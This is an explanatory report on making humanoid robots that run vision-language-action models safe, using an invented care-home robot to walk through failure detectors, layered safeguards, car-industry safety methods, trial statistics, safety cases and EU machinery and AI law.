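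The table shows how well several methods separate failed runs from successful ones in simulation, on tasks the detector had trained on and on new tasks. A value of 100 means every failed run gets a higher failure score than every successful one, and 50 is no better than chance.

| What the detector uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Least probable action token | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Spread of ten sampled movements | 71.3 | 70.8 |
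| Distance of features from those of earlier runs | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| *SAFE*, adding up moments | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| *SAFE*, with memory | 82.3 | 77.0 |

Token probabilities did little better than chance at detecting wrong movements. Sampling ten movements worked better, but it made π0 take about one and a half times as long. Detectors can also do much worse on new tasks than on familiar ones. In one of the simulated tests, a detector using a different measure of distance between features scored 88.4 on familiar tasks and 52.8 on new ones.

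A score of 78 means that the detector ranks a randomly chosen failed run and a randomly chosen successful run in the wrong order 22% of the time. That is useful for calling a carer to check on the robot, but too weak to be the only protection. *SAFE* again scored highest in the physical test, which used a Franka arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. In the examples shown from that test, it raised the alarm after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. If the robot has already spilled the tea, an alarm can only prevent what would have happened next. In simulation, *SAFE* could sometimes raise the alarm before a person would have stepped in.

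The training labels matter even more because, like ordinary success rates, they don't measure how safely the robot moved. The detector therefore learns to give a low failure score to a run in which the robot delivers the tea but elbows a resident on the way.

### Why a calibrated threshold stops working in a new place

The robot stops when the failure score exceeds a threshold. *SAFE* sets this threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the rate of false alarms without assuming any particular distribution of scores.

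In a simplified version, an engineer records 99 successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the 95th of these scores, counting from the lowest. If the robot then completes another successful run under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. *SAFE* uses a threshold that changes during a run, but the reasoning is similar.

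The guarantee holds only if the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that mixing them up would make no statistical difference. Laboratory and care-home runs aren't exchangeable, because steam, a higher camera or a longer arm can change the VLA's features and therefore the scores. Even *SAFE*'s own experiments set the threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones. In both cases the proof no longer covers the 5%, so it is a target that the researchers have to check by experiment.

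In an invented example, the highest scores of successful laboratory runs average 0.40 and those of failed runs average 0.70, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.564 gives false alarms in 5% of successful runs and catches 91% of failures. In the care home, the scores could shift in either direction, which would change both rates.

| Shift in all scores | False alarms | Failures caught |
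|---|---|---|
| None (laboratory) | 5% | 91% |
| Up by 0.10 | 26% | 99% |
| Down by 0.15 | Under 1% | 44% |

Staff would notice the upward shift within a day, because a robot that clears 60 cups would stop needlessly about 15 times. The downward shift is more dangerous, because the detector misses more than half of the failures, and much harder to notice, because the robot stops less often, which looks like an improvement.

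The guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs but doesn't cover missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. To find out how many failures the detector catches, the integrator also has to collect failures in the new place, preferably with a dummy in the resident's chair.

Resetting the threshold takes fairly little work. In the simplified version, limiting false alarms to 5% takes at least 19 successful runs in the new kitchen, and limiting them to 1% takes at least 99, or about 3.3 hours at two minutes a run. Changing the model creates more work because fine-tuning alters the internal features, so the network that takes them as input may need training again, even if the robot and the room stay the same. The researchers also say it is unclear how well such detectors transfer to another robot body or from simulation to reality.

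### Putting the layers together

Kim and colleagues argue that no single mechanism can deal with all these failures. A collision filter can't recognise when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a model that can is too slow to prevent collisions. Training the VLA to be safer improves its usual behaviour, but if it still outputs a dangerous movement, the training can't stop the robot from carrying it out.

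In this design, a monitoring layer collects warning signs from perception, planning and control, and an intervention layer acts on them through two gates. The decision gate checks each plan and sends unsuitable ones back, and the action gate checks commands before they reach the motors. If the care-home robot planned to take a cup from a resident who was still drinking, the decision gate should reject the plan. If the robot planned to take an empty plate but moved its hand too close to the resident's face, the action gate should slow the hand or change its path. Other parts of the software must not be able to bypass the action gate.

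Kim and colleagues call this kind of modularity necessary, which is a stronger claim than the evidence for individual layers supports. A light, slow robot with padded arms could be safe enough in a fenced-off corner with little more than a motor cap. Their claim is about robots around people in open-ended settings, where it is more convincing because nobody can list all the hazards beforehand.

Every extra layer also stops some harmless movements. If three layers each wrongly block 5% of harmless movements, independently of one another, together they block 14%. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest deciding jointly how strict each layer should be, so that the separate safety margins don't add up.

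Layers that share a sensor can also fail together. In the care home, the VLA, the distance filter and the failure detector might all depend on the head camera. Steam on the lens could make the VLA reach for the wrong place, hide the resident from the filter and shift the detector's scores, all at once. A laser scanner at the robot's waist or a camera on the ceiling would give at least one layer a separate view.

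### NVIDIA's Halos

NVIDIA sells a version of this idea. *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* describes hardware and software that the company developed for self-driving cars and has extended to robots, including humanoids. The system's computer, IGX Thor, has a separate safety processor with its own power supply, clocks and connections, so the safety functions should keep working if the part that runs the AI models crashes. NVIDIA describes this processor as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest of four reliability levels in a widely used safety standard. That claim covers what the processor can support and is not a rating of any robot that contains it.

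Halos also includes a design for watching robots through cameras mounted in the building. One program tracks people and machines, and another checks the images for conditions the tracking software wasn't trained for, including a failed light, a blocked lens or steam. A third combines reports from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late. The safety processor then follows fixed rules to slow the robot, stop it or let it continue. If the images become unreliable, it relies on the robot's onboard protection instead.

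No VLA has a built-in signal for unfamiliar scenes. The monitor addresses this weakness, but it checks the input to the tracking software, not the VLA's movements. NVIDIA does not report how many unfamiliar scenes the monitor detects or how often the monitor raises false alarms.

In the worked example, the sensors on a forklift that loads trailers keep mistaking the trailer's walls for obstacles. Halos therefore switches off the onboard protection while the forklift is inside and the cameras show nobody in the loading area. When a worker steps in, Halos switches the protection back on. The certification company TÜV Rheinland inspected this as a safety concept, an inspection that doesn't measure injuries or near misses in use. The approach also adds a new risk, because if the cameras miss a worker, the forklift's own protection stays off while that worker is in the loading area.

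A forklift stays upright when it stops, so the example doesn't test the hardest part of stopping a humanoid, which is keeping it from falling. Agility, which makes Digit, is the humanoid company named as an adopter. According to NVIDIA, Agility is building IGX Thor and the Halos software into Digit's system for detecting people, and NVIDIA's inspection laboratory is checking the safety software before an outside body certifies it. NVIDIA's announcement includes no test of how Digit stops or how often it falls while stopping.

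### What has to be redone in a new body or a new place

Each layer rests on measurements of a particular robot, a particular place, or both.

| Layer | In a new body | In a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Motor caps | Yes. The same torque gives a different force on a longer or shorter arm. | Usually not, unless the people there are frailer or the loads heavier. |
| Distance filter | Yes. The shape of every moving part, the camera positions and the braking ability change. | Yes. Someone has to test whether it detects people in that light, in wheelchairs and behind furniture. |
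| Failure detector | Yes. It probably needs training again, as it may after any fine-tuning. | Yes. The threshold needs new successful runs, and the detection rate needs new failures. |
| Decision gate | Partly. A different robot can carry and reach different things. | Yes. The residents, their needs and the house rules are different. |
| Fallback motions | Yes. Weight, height, feet and motors all affect balance. | Yes. The floor may be wetter, and there may be no room for a step. |
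| Cameras in the building | Partly. The stopping time changes, so the warning distance does too. | Yes. Someone has to install and test them again. |
| Stop button | Yes. Someone has to check what the robot does when a person presses it in mid-step. | Yes. New staff need to know where it is and when pressing it could cause a fall. |

The motor caps are the easiest layer to reuse in another building because they don't depend on what the robot sees. Most of the other layers depend on perception, the behaviour of a particular model or the floor, and all three change with the taller robot in the care home.

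If the robot's battery fails while it is walking, none of its software layers can help. The robot will fall unless it has a backup supply that lasts long enough for it to crouch. The care home can prepare for a fall by choosing a lighter robot or one on wheels, or by keeping residents at least the robot's height away whenever it walks.

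## How can safety be shown for a model built without this robot or place in mind?

Besides installing motor caps and a distance filter, the integrator has to give the care home good reason to believe that the whole robot is safe, even though the company that trained its model knew nothing about this robot, this kitchen or the people who eat there.

Carmakers have dealt with a similar problem for years. Suppliers sell the same braking chip or camera system to many manufacturers, and often design it before they know which car it will go into.

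### Stating assumptions and checking them

Car engineers call a part developed without a particular car in mind a "safety element out of context", a term from ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic failures in cars. The supplier writes down its assumptions of use, the conditions it expects to hold in any car that contains the part, then develops and tests the part against them. The carmaker later compares each assumption with the actual car. If one doesn't hold, the carmaker can change the car, ask the supplier to change the part, or show that the difference does no harm.

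Suppose a camera system detects stop signs from 80 m away, and its supplier assumes it will be used in a car that travels at up to 25 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². From 25 m/s, that car stops in 25² / (2 × 5), or about 63 m, once the brakes act. A lorry that brakes at 3.5 m/s² needs about 89 m from the same speed, so it stops beyond the sign even though the camera system works equally well in both vehicles.

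### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800:2024), which adapts two older car standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera system that misses a sign in low sun. Most of a VLA's mistakes would be of the second kind.

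The document's introduction and contents list don't mention the safety element out of context, but the reasoning is similar. ISO leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, and the AI developers work to the safety requirements that result.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a network that finds stop signs in camera images. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they can accept. They then use the camera's frame rate, the car's top speed and its worst braking performance to work out what the network has to achieve. One requirement is that it detects a stop sign in the right place in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. Another is that it locates the sign to within 1.2 metres.

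These requirements depend on assumptions about the rest of the car. For example, the network's developers may assume that it never receives images that are too dark or noisy, because separate software can reject them and trigger a safe state in the car. If the network meets its requirements only under some conditions, its developers have to tell the team responsible for the whole system, which can then add other protection.

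ISO asks each project to make its own argument for why the AI is safe, instead of setting a general pass mark. It considers AI too varied and fast-changing for detailed requirements to guarantee a low enough risk.

All this is automotive practice, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI on board road vehicles. UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* recommends that humanoid makers borrow lessons from the car industry's methods. UL Solutions sells certification and advice, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation, but it lists ISO/PAS 8800 only among its services for cars.

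### Where the method strains

A stop-sign detector's answer can be checked against the road, but the instruction "clear the table" has no single right answer. A VLA might output 50 rows of 30 numbers, and many different outputs would remove the same cup. Whether any of them is acceptable depends on whether someone is still drinking from the cup. An engineer can limit some consequences, such as how close the hand may come to a face, but can't fully specify correct behaviour. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about modern AI systems in general, which developers train before discovering what they can do.

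Developers also have to discover what a VLA depends on. A supplier of conventional software knows most of its product's dependencies because its engineers wrote them in. A VLA's dependencies come from its training data, without anyone choosing them. It might need its camera at 1.2 m or the plates on the left, and developers notice this only when they move the camera or the plates and the success rate drops. A supplier could therefore list every assumption it knows of and still omit the one that matters in the care home. Tests such as LIBERO-Plus, which change one thing at a time, can help complete the list.

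The open-ended set of tasks makes testing slow. If a robot can apply 10 actions to 20 kinds of object in 15 places, there are 3,000 combinations. At two minutes per trial, 100 trials of each would take 10,000 hours. The integrator can restrict the robot to a short list of tasks, but this gives up much of the flexibility that made a VLA attractive.

Undisclosed training data also makes safety harder to show. ISO's chapter on datasets covers how to analyse them for safety problems, verify them and maintain them. An integrator that builds on GR00T N1.7 can do this for its own demonstrations but not for pre-training datasets that it can't identify.

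The weights can also change after delivery. NVIDIA calls the move from GR00T N1.6 to N1.7 "a drop-in swap", in which the integrator changes the model's name in a command and keeps the existing settings. This replaces the underlying vision-language model and much of the pre-training, so earlier safety tests no longer apply to the installed model. Users also modify the models. The page for NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.5-3B* lists 41 fine-tuned versions and 13 adapters, which are small sets of added weights.

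Lee and colleagues warn that an outside supplier may update a model without telling the company that depends on it. An integrator that stores the weights on the robot can test an update before installing it. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the integrator may not notice the change. ISO's chapter on operation covers retraining, renewed validation, renewed approval and redeployment, so the car industry expects work on an AI system to continue after sale.

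### What developers disclaim

Some developers decline to vouch for the safety of their models. NVIDIA states in its *Safety & Security* sheet for GR00T N1.6 that it neither tested the model for "mission critical applications that require functional safety" nor intends it for such use. An application requires functional safety when people's protection depends on a system working correctly, such as the one that stops a robot's arm. Anyone who uses the model for such applications does so at their "own risk and sole responsibility" and has to add any necessary guardrails.

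NVIDIA's *Explainability* sheet uses the same wording and lists three known risks, all of which apply to the care home. The model may do worse where furniture, objects and lighting vary, may be hard to integrate at a customer's site, and has limited support for some robot bodies.

In a reposted copy of the N1.7 model card, NVIDIA calls for "additional testing using use-case-specific data", both on individual parts and on the whole system. In another reposted copy, NVIDIA makes users responsible for safe integration, including guardrails. Yet in its launch post, NVIDIA described the model as "Factory-floor ready". It justified the phrase by the commercial licence, which permits production use, so the statements don't strictly conflict. But a licence is not evidence of safety, and a hurried buyer could easily read the phrase as a claim that the model is safe.

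NVIDIA uses stronger wording for Cosmos 3, a model from the family behind GR00T 2. According to a reposted copy of the model's safety sheet, NVIDIA calls it "not a safety-certified component" and says it must not be relied on alone for life-critical control without further validation and safeguards.

An assumption of use is much more useful to an integrator than a disclaimer such as "at your own risk", because the integrator can check whether it holds, for example by measuring whether a camera is 1.2 m above the floor. The model card for a copy of *GR00T N1.7* fine-tuned for the SO-101 arm lists conditions that an integrator could check. Its developers limit the model to research on one type of arm, with one camera at the front and one on the wrist, and to certain kinds of tabletop task.

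### The assumptions in the care home

The table applies the car industry's method to the invented care home. It lists assumptions that the developers of the table-clearing model could reasonably have written down.

| Assumption of use | Does it hold? | Evidence needed | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is 1.3 m tall and has the original arms and hands | No | A replay of recorded demonstrations with the motors off, then measurements of reach and force | Fine-tune the model on the new robot and repeat the tests |
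| The head camera is at 1.2 m and has a clear view | No | Success rates at the new height, with and without steam | Record new demonstrations, and make the robot freeze when the image is unclear |
| The original whole-body controller carries out the movements | No | Delay, accuracy and stopping distance with the new controller | Record demonstrations with the new controller |
| The floor is dry and level | Not always | Stops and pushes on a wet floor, with nobody near | Keep the robot out until staff have dried the floor |
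| The robot may remove everything on the table | No | Trials with half-full cups, pill pots and a hearing aid in a napkin | Have staff put finished items on a tray, and let the robot clear only the tray |
| An engineer gives the instructions | No | Trials with the wording that staff and residents use | Accept only a fixed list of requests from staff |
| Nobody is within reach | No | Detection and stopping tests with dummies, wheelchairs and walking frames | Run the robot only when the room is empty |
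| The installed weights are the ones that someone tested | Unknown | A checksum each time the robot starts | Block the start until someone has tested the new weights |
| The training data included people with tremors | Unknown | Dataset records, or trials that imitate a tremor | Keep the robot away from residents' hands |

None of the nine assumptions clearly holds, even though the robot does well in the laboratory. If it is unknown whether an assumption holds, it has to count as failed until someone supplies evidence that it does. Several of the cheapest remedies change how the robot is used in the home without changing the model. For example, running the robot in an empty room satisfies the assumption about people, and a sensor on the door can check that the room stays empty.

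### What clean trials can prove

If a robot fails with probability p on each task, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher failure rate, there would have been a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

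Infobae reports that a humanoid running GR00T 2 Turbo served popcorn in 48 out of 48 trials. This is a strong result for a humanoid, but it is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The next table applies the formula to a robot that does 60 tasks a day, assuming each trial takes two minutes.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures at that rate | Testing time |
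|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6% | 3 or 4 a day | 1.6 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 4 a week | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 17 days | 100 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 46 years | 11 years without a break |

A target of one dangerous failure per million tasks is not too strict, because a thousand robots each doing 60 tasks a day would still produce one about every 17 days. If one dangerous failure occurs during testing, showing that the robots meet this target takes about 4.7 million trials in total.

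Published humanoid tests are usually much smaller. In one task in *CHAMP* (2026), the humanoid scoops popcorn and pours it into a bucket held in its other hand. The team's own model succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and GR00T N1.6 in 4 of 10. Seven successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. *ζ0* (2026) tested six humanoid tasks with ten trials each. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 45 of the 60 trials and a modified version in 51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tests of this size can show that a method works badly, but they provide little evidence about rare injuries.

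The formula also assumes that the trials represent the robot's eventual use. If the danger depends mainly on the building, 48 runs in one room count as a single trial, and the upper bound on the share of buildings where the robot fails is 95%. Tests without a failure in 30 randomly chosen buildings would lower that bound to about 10%.

Strictly speaking, any change to the weights or the cameras also resets the count to zero. An engineer who argues that a small change leaves most of the old evidence valid needs evidence for that too, since tilting the camera by 5 degrees can shorten a reach by 8 cm.

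### How far simulation and automation help

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) measured how well simulated results carry over to a real robot. Hickok built a digital copy of a room and of an SO-101, a small arm whose parts cost around $120 to $150. He then ran four learned policies and one system led by a language model on the same 45 object arrangements in the simulator and on the physical arm.

The simulator ranked all five systems in the right order, but their success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation than in reality. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 56% of simulated attempts and 24% of real ones. When it had to put a single object in a bin, it succeeded in all nine simulated attempts and three of nine real ones. Hickok attributes much of the trouble with the bin tasks to the real plastic bin being lighter and easier to knock out of place than the simulated one.

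An integrator could therefore use a simulator of this quality to choose between two models or to search for arrangements that cause trouble. Counting simulated successes as clean trials would be a mistake, because in 57 paired runs the robot succeeded in simulation but failed on the table, while the reverse happened in only 10. Hickok tested one arm in one real room, and he cites another study in which a different simulator's rankings agreed only weakly with new tests on real robots. A humanoid simulator would need its own check, including whether it simulates falls accurately.

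Automated physical trials avoid the simulator's errors. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system in which a vision-language model generates a task from the objects on the table. The robot attempts it, another vision-language model grades the video, and the next task starts with the table as the robot left it. The team ran more than 3,000 trials this way on Franka and YAM arms. Each station completed 23 trials an hour, compared with 14.8 by hand, and 100 trials took 5 minutes of a person's time instead of 4 hours.

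At that speed, three million trials would take one station about 15 years and a hundred stations about 54 days. A large company could afford a hundred stations, but the result wouldn't support a claim of one dangerous failure in a million. Sandhu and colleagues kept people out of the workspace and limited the arms' speed and force, so their trials provide little evidence about how safe a robot would be among residents. The trials also aren't independent, because each task starts where the last one ended.

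The automatic grader is another weak point. It agreed with human graders on 90.7% of individual yes-or-no questions about the video, but they judged that only about two-thirds of the steps it marked as achieved had been achieved. A grader for dangerous events would have to be far stricter. If it missed half of them, the claim that would otherwise need three million clean trials would need six million apparently clean ones. Sandhu and colleagues recommend their system for screening models before people run controlled tests.

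### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims that can be true or false, evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. For the care home, the main claim might be that this robot won't seriously injure anyone while it clears tables in this dining room. The integrator then breaks this claim into smaller, testable ones.

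| Claim | Evidence | Does it depend on the VLA's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| An arm at rest against someone pushes with no more than 20 newtons | Force measurements while the software commands the arm to push as hard as it can | No |
| The hand slows down before it reaches a person | Tests in this room with dummies and deliberately bad commands | Only if the tests leave out commands that the VLA may produce |
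| A falling robot can't reach a resident | Fall tests, floor markings and a check that people stay behind them | Hardly |
| Nothing the robot carries can scald anyone | Temperature checks in the kitchen | No |
| The VLA rarely commands a dangerous movement | Trials in this room with the installed weights | Entirely |

Most of this evidence remains valid when the model is updated. Engineers can test the motor cap and the distance filter without running the VLA, by sending them the worst commands they can think of.

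Separate protections also reduce the number of trials. Suppose the VLA commands a dangerous movement in at most 1 task in 1,000, the filter misses at most 1 such movement in 100, and the cap and padding fail to prevent an injury in at most 1 of every 100 resulting contacts. If these failures are independent, the injury rate is at most

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million tasks.

Showing that rate by testing the whole robot would take about 30 million trials without a failure. Testing the three parts separately would take 3,000, 300 and 300 such trials. Combining three separate 95% bounds lowers the confidence in the result below 95%, and restoring it would take about 4,900 trials in total.

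The saving depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose steam covers the head camera in 1 task in 1,000, the VLA then moves dangerously one time in ten, and the filter, which uses the same camera, detects nobody. Only the cap and padding are left to prevent injury, and steam alone causes an injury in 1 task in a million, ten times the figure calculated above. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the layers don't share a camera, a power supply or a faulty assumption. Giving the filter its own sensor may improve safety more than thousands of further trials of the VLA.

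Assessors could reasonably disagree about how far to trust the VLA. One might accept the 3,000 trials as evidence. Another might cite NVIDIA's disclaimer and assume that the model commands something dangerous in every task. The filter and the cap would then allow up to one injury in 10,000 tasks, or about one every five and a half months at 60 tasks a day. That assumption is probably far too harsh for a model that usually clears tables well. But if the robot would be safe even under it, no one has to make a new safety argument each time the model's weights change.

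A company that wants to sell a robot also has an incentive to write a safety case that supports a decision it has already made. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or an accredited outside organisation examine each case, and that a registry keep the approved versions so that others can trace later changes. Their example is software that evaluates bids for government contracts, so the approach's value is still untested for humanoid robots, which can injure people by falling on them.

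The integrator also has to update the safety case as the robot or the home changes. Someone should check its claims again after new weights are installed, a camera is moved, a near miss occurs or a resident starts using an unfamiliar kind of walking frame. At the start, the safety case is easiest to defend if the robot clears tables only after the residents have left and staff have closed the door. Staff can record every spill, fall and emergency stop during those hours, and the integrator can use the records to decide whether letting the robot work with anyone else in the room is justified.

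## Which standards and laws apply, and who is responsible?

Even when a robot has a good safety case, it may be unclear who is legally responsible for it. In the European Union, the manufacturer must declare that a machine meets the legal requirements before it goes into use. When one company trains the model, another builds the body and a third combines them, it can be hard to tell which of them is the manufacturer.

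### Which robot standards reach a humanoid

Technical standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission lists a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO (2025) revised last year. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine and doesn't apply where the public or non-working adults have access. Part 2 covers the integration of the robot into a workplace. According to a proposal for a further standard, published by the British trade body MTA, neither part deals with the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance.

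ISO/TS 15066, from 2016, covers contact between workers and the industrial robots that share their space. It limits the force and pressure on each part of the body, and ISO has since added much of this material to ISO 10218-2. For a steady push, the force limit is 65 newtons on the face and 140 on the chest, so an arm capped at 20 newtons is well within both. But if those 20 newtons act through an edge of 0.1 cm², the pressure is 200 newtons per cm², above the limit of 110 for the face. Researchers based the pressure limits on the pain thresholds of healthy adults, so these limits may be too high for a resident with thin skin.

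ISO 13482 is the standard that most closely fits a robot in the care home. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile ones that fetch and carry, but excludes industrial robots and medical devices. ISO later began a revision to cover service robots more generally.

ISO 25785-1, a planned standard for industrial mobile robots that could become unstable without power, is the project that deals most directly with humanoids. According to ISO, it was a working draft in June 2025, and a year later ISO was consulting its committee on a fuller draft. ISO's project page gives no publication date, but wider ballots normally follow this stage, so publication before 2027 is very unlikely. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

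| Standard | Covers | Stops at | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their integration | Public access, risks of moving around | 2025 edition |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Contact between industrial robots and workers | Uses outside industry | 2016 edition, much of it now in ISO 10218-2 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Industrial and medical robots | 2014 edition, with a revision begun |
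| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Homes and other non-industrial places | Committee draft in June 2026 |

Even once ISO 25785-1 is published, it won't fit the care home well because it is meant for industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A locked kitchen might meet that definition, but a dining room full of residents would not. The draft also doesn't cover integration, which ISO plans to address in a separate second part.

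### What EU machinery law requires from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. The original table-clearing robot may therefore have been outside machinery law until someone decided to use its model in a care home.

Manufacturers have to reduce risks in a fixed order. They first remove hazards through design where they can, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about the risks that remain. For hot tea, serving it cooler takes priority over adding a spill detector, which takes priority over posting a warning sign.

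The Regulation has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software that performs a safety function must also allow its safety decisions to be recorded and the records to be kept for a year. A manufacturer can define a task space for "clear the trays in this room" much more easily than for "do whatever the staff ask", so a robot with a short list of tasks can meet these rules more easily.

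Other rules suit a fixed arm better than a humanoid. For example, nothing may impede the stopping of moving parts, but a walking humanoid may need to take another step to avoid falling. If current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the Regulation allows the manufacturer to come as close as possible instead, but nobody has yet established how close a humanoid must come.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks based on current technical standards, even while harmonised ones are missing, and to take account of the state of science and technology. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the review of about 670 existing standards was nearly complete in April, but participants were concerned that these standards only partly covered the new AI requirements.

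### When a learned system needs an outside check

For most machinery, the manufacturer does its own assessment and attaches the CE mark. But a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess products, must examine systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The requirement therefore depends on both what the system does and how it was developed.

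A safety function carries out a protective measure, such as detecting a resident in front of the robot's hand. Clearing a table is not a safety function. The small network that finds people for the distance filter may therefore need an outside examination, while the much larger VLA that moves the arm does not. This is reasonable if the filter and the motor cap can keep any movement the VLA commands safe. If the manufacturer instead relies on the VLA to stop the arm when someone reaches into its path, the VLA is arguably performing a safety function too.

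A conventional scanner used in place of the network may still need the examination, because devices that detect people are on a separate list. Manufacturers can assess these devices themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) argues that the term includes models whose weights stay fixed after training, because their behaviour was still learned and can be hard to predict. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it benefits from a broad reading. The Regulation gives some support to a narrower reading, in which the term means systems that keep changing in use. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifetime, a phrase that doesn't fit a model with fixed weights well.

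Official guidance hasn't resolved this. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the Commission's experts approved four chapters of guidance, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. In October, the draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from its editorial group. The finished guide won't be binding, so a court would have to give the final answer.

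### What the 2026 amendments changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Originally, a high-risk system in a machine would have had to comply with both the Act and machinery law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) ended most of that overlap and entered into force on 27 July, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

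Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The same date applies to AI in other regulated products. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as recruitment. A humanoid sold in early 2027 will therefore be subject to the Machinery Regulation's existing rules on self-evolving systems about 18 months before the added requirements apply. EUROGIP notes that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

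The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy, and monitoring and incident reporting after sale. The rules on data matter most for a reused model. Training and test data must suit the setting where the system will be used, including the place and how people behave there. A manufacturer can't show this for pre-training data that hasn't been disclosed.

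The amendments do little to help the manufacturer get that information. When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, Article 25 of the AI Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, obliges the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and "failure modes", and to give access for testing. But Article 25 is not one of the articles that still apply to machinery, and the Commission does not have to reflect it in machinery law. From August 2028, the manufacturer of a humanoid may have to prove things about training data that only the base model's developer knows, but the developer will have no duty to disclose them.

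It is also unclear whether the new requirements will cover a VLA at all. The amended AI Act counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, which describes a VLA in a humanoid fairly well. However, the system is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment under its own product law. Whether a humanoid needs one depends on the meaning of "self-evolving".

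### When an integrator becomes the manufacturer

In the simplest case, a company puts the model into the taller humanoid and sells the robot under its own name. That makes the company the manufacturer, however small its technical changes. It has to assess the risks, keep the technical documentation for at least ten years, supply instructions, and correct or recall the robot if it turns out not to comply.

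Someone who changes a humanoid after its maker has sold it as a finished machine becomes the manufacturer if the change is a "substantial modification". The European Parliament and Council define this as a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The table applies this definition to the care home.

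| Change to the finished robot | Is it probably a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The integrator installs a model update that the robot maker planned and assessed | No |
| The integrator fine-tunes the robot to work among residents, which requires a new scanner and changes to the safety controller | Yes |
| The integrator fits heavier hands, and the robot needs extra protection against falling | Yes |
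| The integrator fine-tunes the robot to carry tea, and staff prevent scalds by cooling it first | Perhaps not, even though the hazard is new |
| The care home gives the unchanged robot a task outside its instructions | No, but the care home may be responsible for any misuse |

Neither fine-tuning nor a new purpose therefore determines on its own who counts as the manufacturer. The tea example shows a weakness in the definition. The new hazard may be serious, but because the remedy is a kitchen rule rather than a device, the original maker could remain the manufacturer of a robot that now does something the maker never planned. A stricter rule applies to importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

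The robot maker's responsibility can also be unclear. A machine that lacks only the software for an application its maker foresaw counts as complete. A machine that can't perform any specific application and is meant to become part of another machine is "partly completed machinery", and its maker has lighter duties. A maker that sells a general-purpose humanoid with no task software could argue that the robot is partly completed machinery, which would make the integrator the manufacturer from the start.

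If the integrator sells the robot to treat or monitor dementia, the robot may also become a medical device and fall under medical device law. Medical devices remain in the part of the AI Act's product list where the Act's high-risk duties, including those in Article 25, can apply directly.

### Who pays if the robot injures a resident

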